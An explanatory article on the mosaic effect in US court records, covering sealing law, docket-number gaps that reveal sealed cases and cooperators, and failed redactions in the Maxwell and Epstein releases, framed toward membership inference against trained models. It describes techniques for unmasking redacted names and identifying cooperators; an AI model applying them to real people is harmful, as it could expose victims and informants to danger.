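# The mosaic effect in sealed court records, and what it implies for membership inference against trained models

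## What sealing hides, and what the mosaic effect is

The mosaic effect is the exposure of protected information by combining items that are harmless individually. Court files in the United States are vulnerable to it because courts publish most of what they handle and withhold a part. A judge may seal one exhibit while the list of filings, the judgment, the sentencing statistics and press reports on the same case stay public, and an outsider who reads these together can sometimes work out what the exhibit contained. Similar reasoning appears in a newer dispute over large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which companies train on vast collections of text. A person with a stake in a sealed record may want to know whether it was in the training data. The evidence again tends to consist of many weak clues, but these are harder to interpret because a model can learn the same facts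 from public sources.

### Open files and their exceptions

Court records in the United States are public unless a judge or a statute closes them. Lawyers call this the presumption of access, and in 1978, in *Nixon v. Warner Communications*, the Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy judicial records. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026), a study of sealing in the federal courts, argues for openness on the practical ground that outsiders cannot judge how the litigants behaved or how the judge reasoned without the files. Its opening example is a suit in Montana over a rifle that went off by itself. The court sealed the file, including evidence that the manufacturer had known of the defect, and even the title read "Sealed v. Sealed". In 2000 a rifle of the same model killed a nine-year-old on a hunting trip in Montana. The child's family had no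 way of knowing about the earlier case.

The public's right of access to a document begins when a party files it with the court. Before trial, the two sides exchange large quantities of documents in a process called discovery. Most of these never become public, and a judge can keep them confidential with a protective order if there is "good cause". Once a party files one of them, say as an exhibit to a motion for summary judgment (a request that the judge decide without a trial), it becomes a judicial record. The judge must then issue a sealing order to close it, which requires meeting a higher standard. Most federal appeals courts require a compelling reason. They also expect the trial judge to review the material document by document and line by line, consider less drastic measures, and give reasons on the public record. The judge must do this even when both parties want the seal, because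 the right of access belongs to the public.

A sealed record is a court file, or part of one, that a judge or statute closes to the public. Accepted grounds for sealing include protecting trade secrets, national security, medical records and the welfare of children. Judges may also hide an informant's identity or the existence of a wiretap during an investigation.

Redaction is narrower than sealing, since the court still publishes the document with part of it removed or covered. The federal rules require redaction for a short list of details. *Sealed Justice*, Ardia's 2025 survey of local court rules, lists them as Social Security and tax numbers, dates of birth, financial account numbers, the names of minors and home addresses. Beyond that list the federal rules offer little guidance, and 41 of the 94 federal districts have no general sealing rule of their own. Nearly every item on the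 list directly identifies a person. The rest of the document, including its account of what happened, where and when, stays public.

Expungement concerns the record of an arrest or conviction after the case is over. Under some state laws, officials destroy the file, while under others they only close it to most readers, so the term "expunged" doesn't reliably tell you whether the file still exists. An expungement order generally doesn't apply to newspapers that reported the arrest.

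A docket is the numbered public list of a case's filings, with a date and a short description of each. The public reads federal dockets through PACER, the judiciary's online service, which charges fees. A sealed document usually still has an entry on the docket, though in some cases there is none. Engstrom and colleagues found entries as bare as "Sealed Document" and others as full as a sealed declaration in support of a motion for summary judgment, which reveals the type of document and the stage of the case. Such details mattered less before courts went online. Ardia's *Privacy and Court Records* calls that earlier situation "practical obscurity", meaning that the files were public but searching them took so much effort that few people tried.

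### How often judges grant motions to seal

Judges grant most requests to seal federal court records, although the appellate standard would lead one to expect sealed records to be rare and carefully chosen. Engstrom and colleagues studied the dockets of over 2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2011. They pulled every docket entry containing the string "seal", labelled 2,500 of them by hand, and trained software on the labels to classify the rest. By that count, judges denied about 11% of requests. The researchers then read more than 600 orders themselves and found that judges granted 96% of requests in full, granted another 1.6% in part and refused 2.4%. They think the software's denial rate was higher probably because it sometimes mistook a ruling on another motion for a ruling on sealing, and judges refuse other motions more often. They therefore give a cautious estimate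 that judges grant "at least 90%" of sealing requests.

A high grant rate does not prove that judges are careless, because lawyers who expect a strict judge may ask only when they are confident of succeeding, as the researchers note. The wording of the orders is better evidence. About half cite no legal standard, and the most common standard among the rest is "good cause", which in most circuits is the test for protective orders. Only one order in ten contains any attempt to apply the law to the facts. Only about 1 request in 14 is contested, and three quarters draw no visible response from the other side. These findings come from civil litigation more than a decade ago, and the researchers followed each case for at most three years. The findings should not be applied to criminal cases, where the reasons for secrecy are often stronger.

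More than half of the orders studied sealed whole filings, and judges almost never refused a request on the ground that redaction would be enough. A sealed record may therefore be mostly ordinary argument around one confidential figure. The sealed material may even be public already. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, it included New York Times articles and an arrest report from a police department's public website.

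The test itself also has a gap, even when a judge applies it faithfully. The judge reviews each document or line for the injury its disclosure would cause, so a line that is harmless alone will tend to be disclosed, whatever it might add to a press report or a filing in another court.

### The mosaic argument in secrecy cases

Pozen, then a law student at Yale, described the "mosaic theory" in 2005 as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: scattered items that are of little use to their holder separately become significant when combined, because the combination shows how they relate. Governments use this method to gather intelligence, and worry that others will use it on information they hold themselves. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article about a test called "Operation Mosaic". Judge Williams of the federal appeals court in Washington later recounted that,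 in this test, the bureau looked at innocuous-seeming information it had released under the Freedom of Information Act.

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal agencies' records, subject to exemptions, one of which covers classified national security material. The mosaic theory became a legal argument under this Act. An agency can concede that a requested item is trivial and still withhold it by arguing that an adversary who holds related pieces could complete the picture. The Supreme Court supported this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims*, saying that what looks trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene. Judges have continued to quote that line, as emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* notes. Agencies raised the argument more often and more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001.

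Two appeals courts considered the mosaic argument in 2002, after the government closed all the deportation hearings it had labelled "special interest" to the press and public. In *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a senior FBI counterterrorism official argued in a declaration that how one detainee had entered the country might reveal little, but a terrorist organisation that knew this for all the detainees would learn which routes worked. He added that the government could not close hearings one at a time, because an observer would learn from its choices what it was looking for. The Third Circuit admitted that this evidence was to some degree speculative but deferred to it, and confined its ruling to this narrow class of cases.

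The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, holding that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend deportation hearings. It struck down the blanket closure because nobody had held a hearing in the individual case to decide whether secrecy was necessary, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court affirms openness of immigration proceedings* (2002). The government could still ask for closure case by case, or present particular evidence in secret. The official's cleverer point is correct as far as it goes, since a pattern of closures does reveal information. But accepting it would justify closing any category of hearings that includes a single sensitive one, and would leave courts little to review.

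In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), Pozen accepted the theory as essentially valid but criticized its use as unfalsifiable and prone to overbreadth. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he explained that any fact can become dangerous in some context, so the argument extends to pretty much anything. The requester cannot rebut it, because the adversary is hypothetical and the missing pieces are unknown. That makes it attractive to an agency whose other grounds are weak. When the interviewer suggested that agencies know best what an enemy could do with a fragment, Pozen agreed that judges should defer to them, but not give up review altogether. He said people always draw inferences across pieces of information, so every secrecy case is essentially a mosaic case and none deserves special treatment for using the word.

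At that time, Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the mosaic argument had lost. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of warrants that allow a search without immediate notice to the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt to the pattern. The judge examined the claim independently, found it too weak and ordered release. Pozen also pointed out that the government wins most national security litigation, so having only one known loss is weaker evidence about the mosaic argument in particular than it seems. A more recent decision, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), concerned a request for the FBI's own files on mosaic theory. The appeals court set aside the FBI's win in the lower court because the bureau had not properly explained how it had searched and sorted those files. Judges who have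 resisted the mosaic argument have mostly done so by asking for reasons specific enough to check.

Jaffer (2010) argues in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but becomes problematic when used as an argument for withholding information.

### From secrecy to data protection

In May 2013 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) applied the idea to published data, where people can test it. Its memorandum M-13-13, *Open Data Policy*, told federal agencies to favor publishing their data but warned of the "mosaic effect", in which a dataset that could not identify anyone in isolation might do so in combination with other available information. Before releasing anything sensitive, an agency had to consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". OMB described this as a risk analysis, often statistical, whose parameters change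 as technology and the stock of public information change. The term still caused unease. Federal News Network's *Open data order policy ushers in new norm* (2013) quoted one commentator who welcomed much of the policy but was troubled by the mosaic wording.

In January 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum with *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, which keeps the definition and names law enforcement interests alongside privacy and national security. It requires agencies to reassess the risk before each new release of de-identified data, meaning data stripped of names and other identifiers. It also states that "in case of doubt, openness should prevail."

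The change of setting partly answers Pozen's objection. Nobody can check what an unnamed foreign service might do with an unnamed fragment, but a researcher can try combining a published dataset with other sources, count how many people this identifies correctly, and report the rate. A mosaic claim about court records can meet that standard and should be required to. However, the OMB rules bind executive branch agencies and not courts, so they do not require a judge or clerk to compare a filing with everything else in public view before releasing it.

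### Four things an outsider may learn

"Working out a sealed record" can mean learning any of four things. Suppose a family sues the maker of a faulty heater, and the docket lists a sealed declaration filed with the motion for summary judgment. A reader of the docket then knows that a sealed record *exists*. Later the judge publishes an opinion saying that the company knew of the fault before the sale, and the reader can guess part of what the declaration *says*. The opinion calls the firm that made the valve "Supplier A", but a trade magazine once named the heater's only valve supplier, so the reader can tell *whom* the passage concerns. The fourth thing is whether the declaration was *in a dataset*, such as the text on which some company trained a language model, and the docket, the opinion and the magazine give no evidence about that.

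The magazine is an example of auxiliary information, which is whatever an outsider already knows or can look up and uses in the attempt. The judge cannot control this part of the mosaic and usually cannot see it, and it grows with every year that the file stays sealed. An outsider can also know every fact in the declaration from other sources and have no idea whether a copy ever left the courthouse. Conversely, learning that a person's file is in a dataset can reveal something private about that person without any access to the text, for example if the dataset holds only files from psychiatric commitment cases.

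Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a dataset or in a model's training data. A teacher who suspects that a pupil saw an exam paper before sitting it has a similar problem. A high mark proves little, because a good pupil does well on most papers. So the teacher compares it with the pupil's marks on equally hard papers that the pupil cannot have seen, and with the marks of similar pupils who are known not to have seen this one. An unexplained jump on this paper is a reason for suspicion, but the marks alone cannot rule out an innocent explanation, since the same questions may have been in the textbook. Testers look for a comparable jump in how a model handles one document, which requires careful statistics.

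## Inferring that a sealed record exists from gaps in public dockets

The easiest thing for an outsider to learn about a sealed record is that it exists, because this often takes only counting. Federal district courts number their cases in order. In 3:25-cr-00017, 3 is the office that took the case, 25 is the year (2025), cr means criminal, and 00017 marks the seventeenth case in that year's sequence. If the public can look up numbers 16 and 18 but not 17, the court is probably keeping a case out of view. Filings within a case are also numbered, so the same reasoning works on a single docket.

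### Missing case numbers

Sometimes a single case number is enough to infer that sealed records exist. In December 2025 a magistrate judge in Washington, D.C., unsealed his authorisation, under case number 25-sz-50, of the seizure of a tanker that had left Venezuela. Lee (2026), in *DDC Sealing Games in Shadow SZ Docket*, describes looking up the case on PACER the next morning, finding it still listed as "SEALED v. SEALED", and concluding from the number that there must be at least 49 earlier seizure cases. The conclusion holds if the clerk started at 1 and skipped no numbers, but it doesn't show what the government seized in those cases.

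An outsider with a list of all the public cases can also estimate how many are hidden. If the highest visible number in a series is N, and the public can open P of the cases up to that number, then N − P cases are missing, a share of (N − P)/N. For example, if a court's last public criminal case of the year is number 200, and the public can open 188 of the cases up to that number, then 12 are missing, or 6%.

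Journalists used this method twenty years ago, when the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press searched for gaps in the criminal case numbers of the federal court in Washington. It found 469 cases from the five years to the end of 2005 in which the government had indicted people in complete secrecy and in some instances tried and sentenced them. The court had handled nearly 3,000 criminal cases in that time. Officials attributed the gaps to a computer glitch with no easy fix. According to the Reporters Committee's *5,000 Secret Court Files Across U.S., AP Reports* (2006), the Associated Press found nearly 5,000 secret federal cases nationwide at about the same time, and at least two federal appeals courts had already held such secret docketing unconstitutional.

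The committee distinguished ordinary sealed cases, whose numbers appear on the public docket, from these cases, whose numbers do not. A listing marked "sealed" shows an outsider that a sealed record exists, but a number that returns nothing might have an innocent explanation.

### The official count for 2006

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, could find out what the gaps were because it had access that outsiders lack. For its report *Sealed Cases in Federal Courts* (2009), two researchers started with every case filed in 2006, read the docket sheets of sealed cases in the courts' internal system, and asked clerks to explain any case number that seemed to be missing. They looked about two years after filing and counted only cases that were entirely closed to the public.

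The researchers found that sealing was rare in civil cases (0.2%) and criminal cases (1.6%), but much more common in cases before magistrate judges (16%) and in those filed as miscellaneous matters (34%). Magistrate judges handle warrants and other preliminary matters, and 83% of the sealed magistrate cases in the researchers' sample were applications for search warrants, phone-tracking orders and the like.

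A gap in the magistrate series is most likely to be a warrant application, but a gap in the criminal series is much harder to interpret. About 65% of the sealed criminal cases were indictments kept secret until an arrest, prosecutions of juveniles, or cases involving cooperation or continuing investigations. Courts seal these for quite different reasons, and a reader can't tell from a missing number which kind of case it is. Some courts make the guess easier by numbering one kind of matter separately. One district had its own series for wiretaps, with 35 cases in 2006, all of them sealed. Anyone who learned the last number in that series would have known how many wiretap matters the court had opened that year.

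The researchers also found gaps and seals that had nothing to do with secrets. Clerks had sealed 30 civil cases to stop lawyers from filing papers in the wrong case, and some courts sealed temporary records used only to help lawyers open cases online. The researchers judged that 16 civil and 23 criminal cases had been sealed by mistake or kept sealed too long. Expungement is another cause. A member of one clerk's staff told the researchers that a criminal case in that district had been expunged, but when they asked for more information, a colleague replied that the first person should have denied that the case existed.

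A completely sealed case may still have left traces elsewhere. Researchers found 82 sealed appeals among those filed in 2006, and the appeals courts had resolved 40 of them with public opinions. Commercial databases may also keep a copy of a docket sheet that was public before the court sealed it.

### The San Diego study

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Doxing the Docket*, repeated the exercise from outside the court system. The five computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego presented it in February as work in progress, and the SIGCOMM conference has since accepted a paper of theirs on inferring sealed federal cases. The simplest method would be to buy a report of all case numbers from the courts. At ten cents a page, the reports for only 20 of the 94 districts over five years came to about $12,200, so continuous tracking would be expensive.

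The researchers used CourtListener, a free online archive of court records. A case that appears there is public, so they could cross its number off the sequence and treat the remaining numbers as possibly sealed. But districts number cases differently. Some run one sequence across all their offices and others run one for each office, so a researcher who assumes the wrong system will find gaps that do not exist. Some also reserve ranges of numbers for special purposes, which leaves blocks of numbers that were never assigned to a case. The researchers still got decent results from the free data, and attributed the outlying districts to numbering schemes they could correct for.

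Gaps reveal only the cases that are sealed now. To find cases that had once been sealed, the researchers compared each public case's filing date with the date CourtListener added it. A long delay suggests that the case was sealed in between. By this measure, about 18% of criminal cases, 24% of magistrate cases and 0.1% of civil cases had once been sealed. Half of the sealed criminal cases were unsealed within 30 days. Civil seals last much longer, and 72% of the sealed civil cases were still sealed.

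The delay can also come from the archive or the clerk. CourtListener covers some districts poorly because those courts do not publish a feed of new filings, though the researchers know in advance which ones. Prisoners often file complaints on paper, and clerks may enter them weeks later but date them to the day they arrived or were posted. Such a case looks as if it was sealed and later unsealed. This matters most for civil cases because genuine seals are rare among them. At a rate of 0.1%, ten of 10,000 civil cases are sealed. If clerks enter only ten other complaints late enough to trigger the test, half of the flagged cases are false positives. Any such false positives are now open, so removing them would push the share of sealed civil cases that remain sealed above 72%.

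| Type of case | Federal Judicial Center: cases filed in 2006 and still sealed about two years later | Shu and colleagues: cases ever sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 576 of 245,326 (0.2%) | 0.1% |
| Criminal | 1,077 of 66,458 (1.6%) | 18% |
| Magistrate judge | 15,177 of 97,155 (16%) | about 24% |
| Miscellaneous | 8,121 of 24,099 (34%) | no estimate |

The elevenfold difference in the criminal row overstates the rise in secrecy. The Center deliberately studied older cases to exclude those sealed only briefly, and most of the San Diego team's criminal cases would have been unsealed long before two years were up. The fair comparison is with the team's gap count for cases filed in 2023, which indicates that courts are sealing about twice as many criminal cases and 3.5 times as many magistrate cases as in 2006. The researchers say that growth in prosecutions and warrants cannot account for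 the increase.

Relabelling might explain part of the increase, but not much of it. Districts differ in whether they give a warrant application a magistrate or a miscellaneous number. About 58% of the sealed miscellaneous cases in the Center's sample, or some 4,700, were warrant-type applications. If every district had given these applications magistrate numbers in 2006, the sealed magistrate total would have been less than a third higher. The researchers call the rise unexplained.

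A whistleblower who brings a civil suit on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act must file under seal, and the government then has 60 days, which judges can extend, to decide whether to take over the suit. The Center found that about 15% of such suits from the early 2000s were still sealed in late 2009, although courts had marked most of the oldest ones as closed. Some judges explained that the seals remained because nobody had asked them to lift them.

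### Gaps inside a criminal case

Missing numbers do more harm inside a single criminal docket, where they can expose a cooperator. A cooperator is a defendant who gives prosecutors information or testimony against other people, usually hoping for a shorter sentence. If the help amounts to "substantial assistance", the government may file a motion under section 5K1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines, and the judge may then impose a sentence below the recommended range.

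*In the Matter of Docketing Procedures Which Identify Cooperators* (2018), a general order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska, describes how the court's filing system reveals which defendants have cooperated. The system numbers every document, but only court users can see the entry for a sealed one, so the public list might skip from 24 to 26. The court found that people were using these gaps to work out who had cooperated, and that many of them were prisoners or prisoners' friends and relatives.

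*Survey of Harm to Cooperators* (Williams, Stienstra and Astrada, 2016), another Federal Judicial Center study, provides the best evidence of the consequences. Federal judges, prosecutors' offices, defence lawyers and probation chiefs were asked about the previous three years, and they reported at least 571 instances of harm or threats to defendants and witnesses. According to the Nebraska court's account of the survey, 71% of those asked replied, the reports included the murders of 31 cooperating defendants, and in 363 instances the person was identified from court documents. The court also cited more than 1,900 requests by prisoners for their own paperwork, to prove to others they had not cooperated.

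These counts include only what officials and lawyers had heard about. Two offices may have reported the same attack, and many threats presumably reached none of them. The survey also cannot show the average cooperator's risk. Still, 363 is large relative to 571, and the respondents included both prosecutors and defence lawyers, who often disagree about secrecy. It's reasonable to conclude that court files were a common way of identifying people, although the survey does not isolate the effect of skipped docket numbers.

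### Making every docket look alike

Sealing only the cooperators' documents is a poor remedy because the seal then identifies the people it is meant to protect. The Nebraska court considered publishing all plea agreements except those with cooperation terms, but saw that this would reveal the cooperators by elimination. Blacking out the cooperation clause had the same defect, since only cooperators' agreements would have the blank space. According to Prison Legal News, a standing order in eastern North Carolina requires courts to automatically seal motions about a defendant's substantial assistance. Such a rule has the same weakness unless the court also hides the docket entries or adds similar ones to other cases.

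Courts can instead put a sealed entry in every case. In June 2016 a committee of the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, recommended this as an interim measure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware adopted this approach in December with its *Standing Order* (2016). Prosecutors there must file a sealed attachment with every plea agreement, indicating whether any terms concern cooperation, and another before every sentencing. The court also closes part of each plea and sentencing hearing, unless the parties agree otherwise and the judge approves, so that a closed courtroom doesn't indicate cooperation either.

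The effect can be calculated from the base rate, which here is the share of sentenced people who are cooperators before an observer looks at any docket. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Extent of §5K1.1 Substantial Assistance Departures by Type of Crime* gives the numbers for fiscal 2025: 5,423 of 66,662 sentenced people received a substantial-assistance reduction, or 8.1%. Suppose that every one of them has a sealed entry on the docket, and that a fraction f of the other 61,239 also has one. The chance that a person with a sealed entry is a cooperator is then

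5,423 / (5,423 + 61,239 × f).

| Non-cooperators who also have a sealed entry | Chance that a person with a sealed entry cooperated | Non-cooperators whose docket clears them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | All |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 50% | 15% | 50% |
| All | 8.1% | None |

A few decoys help a good deal, and at one in ten the observer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The last column shows the reason to put the entry on every docket. As long as some non-cooperators have clean dockets, other prisoners can demand to see one and suspect anyone who cannot produce it. When every docket has the entry, nobody can use a docket to show that someone did or did not cooperate. This is similar to differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's record barely changes what is published.

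The calculation assumes an observer who knows only the national figure, but cooperation rates vary widely by place. In fiscal 2017, the rate was 10.8% nationally, 2.6% in western Washington and 34.8% in eastern Pennsylvania. When dockets are identical, an observer's best estimate of the chance that a defendant cooperated is the local rate, and a one-in-three chance may be enough to put somebody in danger. The 8.1% figure also underestimates cooperation, since it omits people whose help did not earn a motion and those whose sentences a judge reduced later.

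Nebraska instead eliminated the gaps. Its court files supplementary plea agreements in a separate sealed docket and handles certain other requests through unnumbered entries, so the numbering on the public docket stays unbroken. This method protects people well if clerks follow it consistently, but it gives the public less information than a uniform sealed entry does. A reader of a Delaware docket at least knows that a sealed attachment exists and can ask a judge to open it.

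### How appeals courts have ruled

Two appeals courts have supported this kind of secrecy, on different grounds. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Doe* (2017), a defendant had helped prosecutors in a case involving an international drug cartel, and the trial judge refused to seal the documents that revealed his cooperation. The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the public had a First Amendment right to see them. It found that disclosure created a substantial probability of harm to the defendant, his family and continuing investigations, and that nothing short of sealing would prevent it. It ordered the lower court to seal the documents and replace the docket text that mentioned section 5K1.1. The judges also wrote approvingly of the committee's proposal, saying that a sealed supplement in all criminal dockets would keep cooperation from becoming immediately apparent. But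 the ruling depended on evidence about one defendant, so it did not settle whether a court may seal a document in every case without examining the facts of each.

That question reached the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Kincaide* (2024). In the federal court in western Kentucky, every case that ends in a guilty plea has a sealed supplement, which contains either a cooperation agreement or a statement that there is none. A man awaiting trial in a Kentucky state court asked to see the supplement in someone else's federal case, hoping it held an agreement he could use in his defence. He argued that a blanket sealing order could not override his First Amendment right of access.

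The Sixth Circuit held that there was no such right. It applied the Supreme Court's "experience and logic" test, which asks whether the public has historically had access to a type of record and whether access helps the process work. On experience, the judges reasoned that substantial-assistance agreements date only from the 1980s and that courts have never followed a consistent practice. By 2016, 33 districts were making criminal cases look identical to obscure cooperation. On logic, the judges thought openness would endanger cooperators and discourage others from coming forward. The court distinguished its own 2002 ruling on deportation hearings because those hearings had historically been open.

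The historical argument is weaker than the one about safety. Many of the secrecy policies are a reaction to online dockets, so counting them as evidence against a tradition of access is somewhat circular. The man who sought the document argued that access had been easier before PACER, but the judges found that he had little evidence. Because they found no First Amendment right, they didn't have to decide whether safety required sealing every supplement.

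Other challenges to sealing remain possible. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that the First Amendment right covers cooperation addenda, but the Sixth Circuit declined to follow that ruling, citing its lack of reasoning. In 2020 the Tenth Circuit considered a nearly identical sealing policy under the older common-law right of access and held that a defendant was entitled to see his own supplement. *Kincaide* did not address the common-law right because nobody had raised it. A cooperation agreement may also come out at trial, since prosecutors who call a cooperator as a witness must give the defence any agreement they know of.

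### The objection from openness

In *Can Federal Sentencing Remain Transparent?*, federal judge Hornby (2019) argues against disguising a defendant's cooperation. Hornby points out that almost all federal convictions now come from guilty pleas, so sentencing is the main chance for the public to see justice done. Congress requires judges to state their reasons for a sentence in open court. If a judge gives a drug dealer half the usual term because he cooperated and conceals that reason, victims cannot understand the result, and defence lawyers cannot argue that their own clients deserve the same. The public may also doubt sentences in which cooperation played no part, because it cannot tell which explanations are complete. Hornby considers national statistics an inadequate substitute, since they do not allow anyone to judge an individual sentence.

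Hornby accepts that a judge may seal the details of someone's cooperation for a limited time, case by case, and has granted such requests himself. He objects to hiding the fact that cooperation affected the sentence at all. This objection applies more strongly to Delaware's practice of closing parts of hearings than to putting a sealed sheet in each file, because the sheet leaves the judge free to explain the sentence aloud. But an open explanation would reveal what the sheet is meant to hide, so a court that wants its dockets to conceal cooperation has to conceal it in the courtroom and the transcript too. This is why the policy tends to expand.

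As a compromise, a task force suggested in 2018 that courts move plea and sentencing documents into separate electronic folders, which lawyers could open from anywhere and everyone else could read only at a courthouse. That would restore some of the practical obscurity of paper files. By then, the rules committees had declined to write secrecy about cooperation into the national criminal rules. Hornby described the result in 2019 as a patchwork, with practices sometimes differing between judges in the same district.

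Hornby also doubts that disguise works, because the course of the case, testimony and what co-defendants already know can all give a cooperator away. This limits what identical dockets can do, but they can still protect people whom no other source would expose. The 363 instances in the survey suggest that court documents were an important source. It is unknown how many people identical dockets protect. The survey covered roughly 2012 to 2015, before the committee's recommendation, so it cannot show whether harm fell as more districts adopted the practice. A uniform entry also leaves the rest of the public record unchanged. The Sentencing Commission, for example, publishes data on individual sentences that outsiders can sometimes link to named dockets. An observer who has such information may start from an estimate well above 8.1%, which the sealed entry will not lower.

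## Recovering redacted words from the text left around them

A redacted document gives an outsider more to work with than a missing docket number does, because most of the text is still there. The surrounding sentence and the width of the hidden word offer clues, and the word often appears elsewhere in the same file or in related ones. In the crudest failures, the hidden word can still be extracted from the file, while in subtler ones only a measurement remains, such as its width, which an outsider can check against a list of names.

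### Text left under the black box

A PDF file usually stores a page as a set of instructions for which characters to print, in which font and where. Drawing a black rectangle over a name adds an instruction but leaves the name in the file, so a reader can select the area, copy it and paste the name into another document. A proper redaction tool deletes the characters before drawing the rectangle. The two results look the same on screen, which helps explain why people keep making the mistake.

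In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) searched about 10 million federal court documents in CourtListener's archive for boxes drawn over text that was still present. They found 6,541 names in 710 documents and about 140,000 words in all, including whole paragraphs. The failure rate among redacted filings is unknown, because most documents in the archive contain no redactions and the researchers did not count how many do. They gave their findings to the courts, which notified the people affected.

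They also tested 11 popular redaction tools. Two of them, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, left the full text under the box, and their developers have since fixed the fault. The other nine deleted the text.

This failure made news again in December 2025, when the Justice Department began publishing its files on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Readers found that they could copy hidden text out of some documents, and Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes doing so with an exhibit from a civil suit over Epstein's estate. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, traced the examples he checked to older court filings that the department had published separately, though many people had blamed the new release. In the new files that he sampled, the department had turned each page into an image and blacked out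 the pixels, so no text remained underneath. His sample was small, and he allowed that there might be exceptions among the 4,085 PDFs.

### The word index of the Maxwell deposition

A redactor can remove a word completely from one document and still reveal it by publishing another. In October 2020 a federal court released the transcript of a deposition (sworn testimony taken out of court) that Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Jeffrey Epstein, had given in 2016 in a defamation suit. According to GBH (2020), the two sides began arguing over the redactions in July and were still revising them the day before the release. The judge then reviewed the proposals and added a few redactions of her own.

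The transcript included an alphabetical index listing the pages on which each word appeared. The redactors blacked out the sensitive words in the index but left their entries in alphabetical order, with the page numbers visible. Journalists at Slate worked out several of the redacted names within hours.

Suppose a blacked-out entry in a transcript's alphabetical index comes between "market" and "match". The hidden word could be Marsh, Martin or Mason, but not Smith. If a second blacked-out entry has the same page numbers, the two words are probably a first name and a surname. The reader can then check which candidate fits the sentences on those pages. Lowering the Bar's *Another Lesson About Redaction* points out that solving one entry also reveals every other page where the word occurs, however well the redactors covered it there. In the real transcript, according to Above the Law's *Problems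 With Redactions*, the redactors had missed one occurrence of a hidden name, which confirmed a guess. The journalists also relied on auxiliary information from press coverage about who moved in Epstein's circle.

The court learned from this and redacted the indexes in later releases, according to Miami Herald's *More Maxwell documents are released*. But it was unsealing the case in stages, so it published some documents several times with slightly different redactions. One version of the deposition had new redactions, which do little to hide words from readers who kept an earlier copy.

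### Inconsistent copies in the 2026 Epstein releases

The largest Epstein release, some 3 million pages on January 30, 2026, had the same weakness on a much greater scale. The department had to hide victims' identities throughout. WYSU's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reports that some names appeared in whole or in part, with the first name in one document and the surname in another. In a letter to federal judges, the department acknowledged that victims and their lawyers were still supplying identifiers it had not searched for, such as nicknames and email addresses. *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in*, an Associated Press report in SCMP, also describes bank account and Social Security numbers in full view.

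The department withdrew many files to redact them again. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) compared a copy of the original release with what was online about two weeks later and found that the department had removed more than 500,000 files. Six months after the release, DW's reporters could still identify dozens of files that exposed survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, redactors had covered a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. The department had also published two copies of one recorded phone call, only one of which had the caller's number bleeped out. The department's inspector general is now auditing the redaction process, and in November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration's handling of the release (Newsday, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of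 Epstein records*, 2026).

These failures had little to do with file formats. Each occurrence of a name is another chance to miss it. If a name occurs k times and reviewers miss a fraction q of occurrences, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If a name occurs 100 times and each occurrence has a 1% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 63%. This assumes that misses are independent. A computer search for the name would catch most occurrences together, but it would also miss every misspelling and nickname together. Drawing redaction boxes carefully does not solve this. The department's image-based method was sound in the files Wyatt checked, but the later releases still exposed people.

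### How the width of a gap rules out names

Letters in most fonts have different widths. When a typical redaction tool deletes a word, it leaves a gap of exactly the same width so that the rest of the line does not move. Someone who knows the font can then test whether a candidate name would have filled the gap.

Bland and colleagues list the letter widths of Times New Roman in the units of the font file. An "l" is 569 units wide, an "e" 909, a "d" 1,024 and a "W" 1,933. Adding up the letters of four surnames of equal length gives:

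- Hill: 3,186
- Reed: 4,208
- Beck: 4,208
- Ward: 4,549

A gap of 4,208 units fits Reed and Beck but not Hill or Ward. In 12-point type, the gap for Ward would be only about 0.7 millimetres wider than the gap for Reed, but a PDF records positions far more finely than that. In Courier, where every character has the same width, all four names would leave the same gap.

PDFs exported from Microsoft Word can leak more. Word lays out each line using letter widths that differ slightly from those in the font, and when it saves a PDF it corrects the accumulated error with tiny shifts along the line. The size and position of these shifts depend on the preceding letters and their order. If a redactor deletes a name from the finished PDF, shifts that the name influenced may remain on the visible letters to its right, and these can sometimes distinguish two names of equal width.

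Four of the nine tools that deleted the text preserved both the width and the shifts, and two preserved only the width. The other three, including Adobe Acrobat on its normal setting, turned the page into an image, from which a reader can still estimate the width.

None of these measurements contains a name, so Edact-Ray, the researchers' software, takes a list of candidate names, works out what trace each would have left, and discards those that do not match. The list is an essential second source, and it may be a census table of surnames, a voter roll or a company's staff directory. If the right name isn't on it, the software returns nothing or, worse, only wrong names.

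### Measuring the leak in bits

Researchers measure such leaks in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, so 2 bits cut it to a quarter and b bits divide it by 2^b. Going the other way, singling out one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits. The average leak from a redaction is

Σ p × log₂(1/p),

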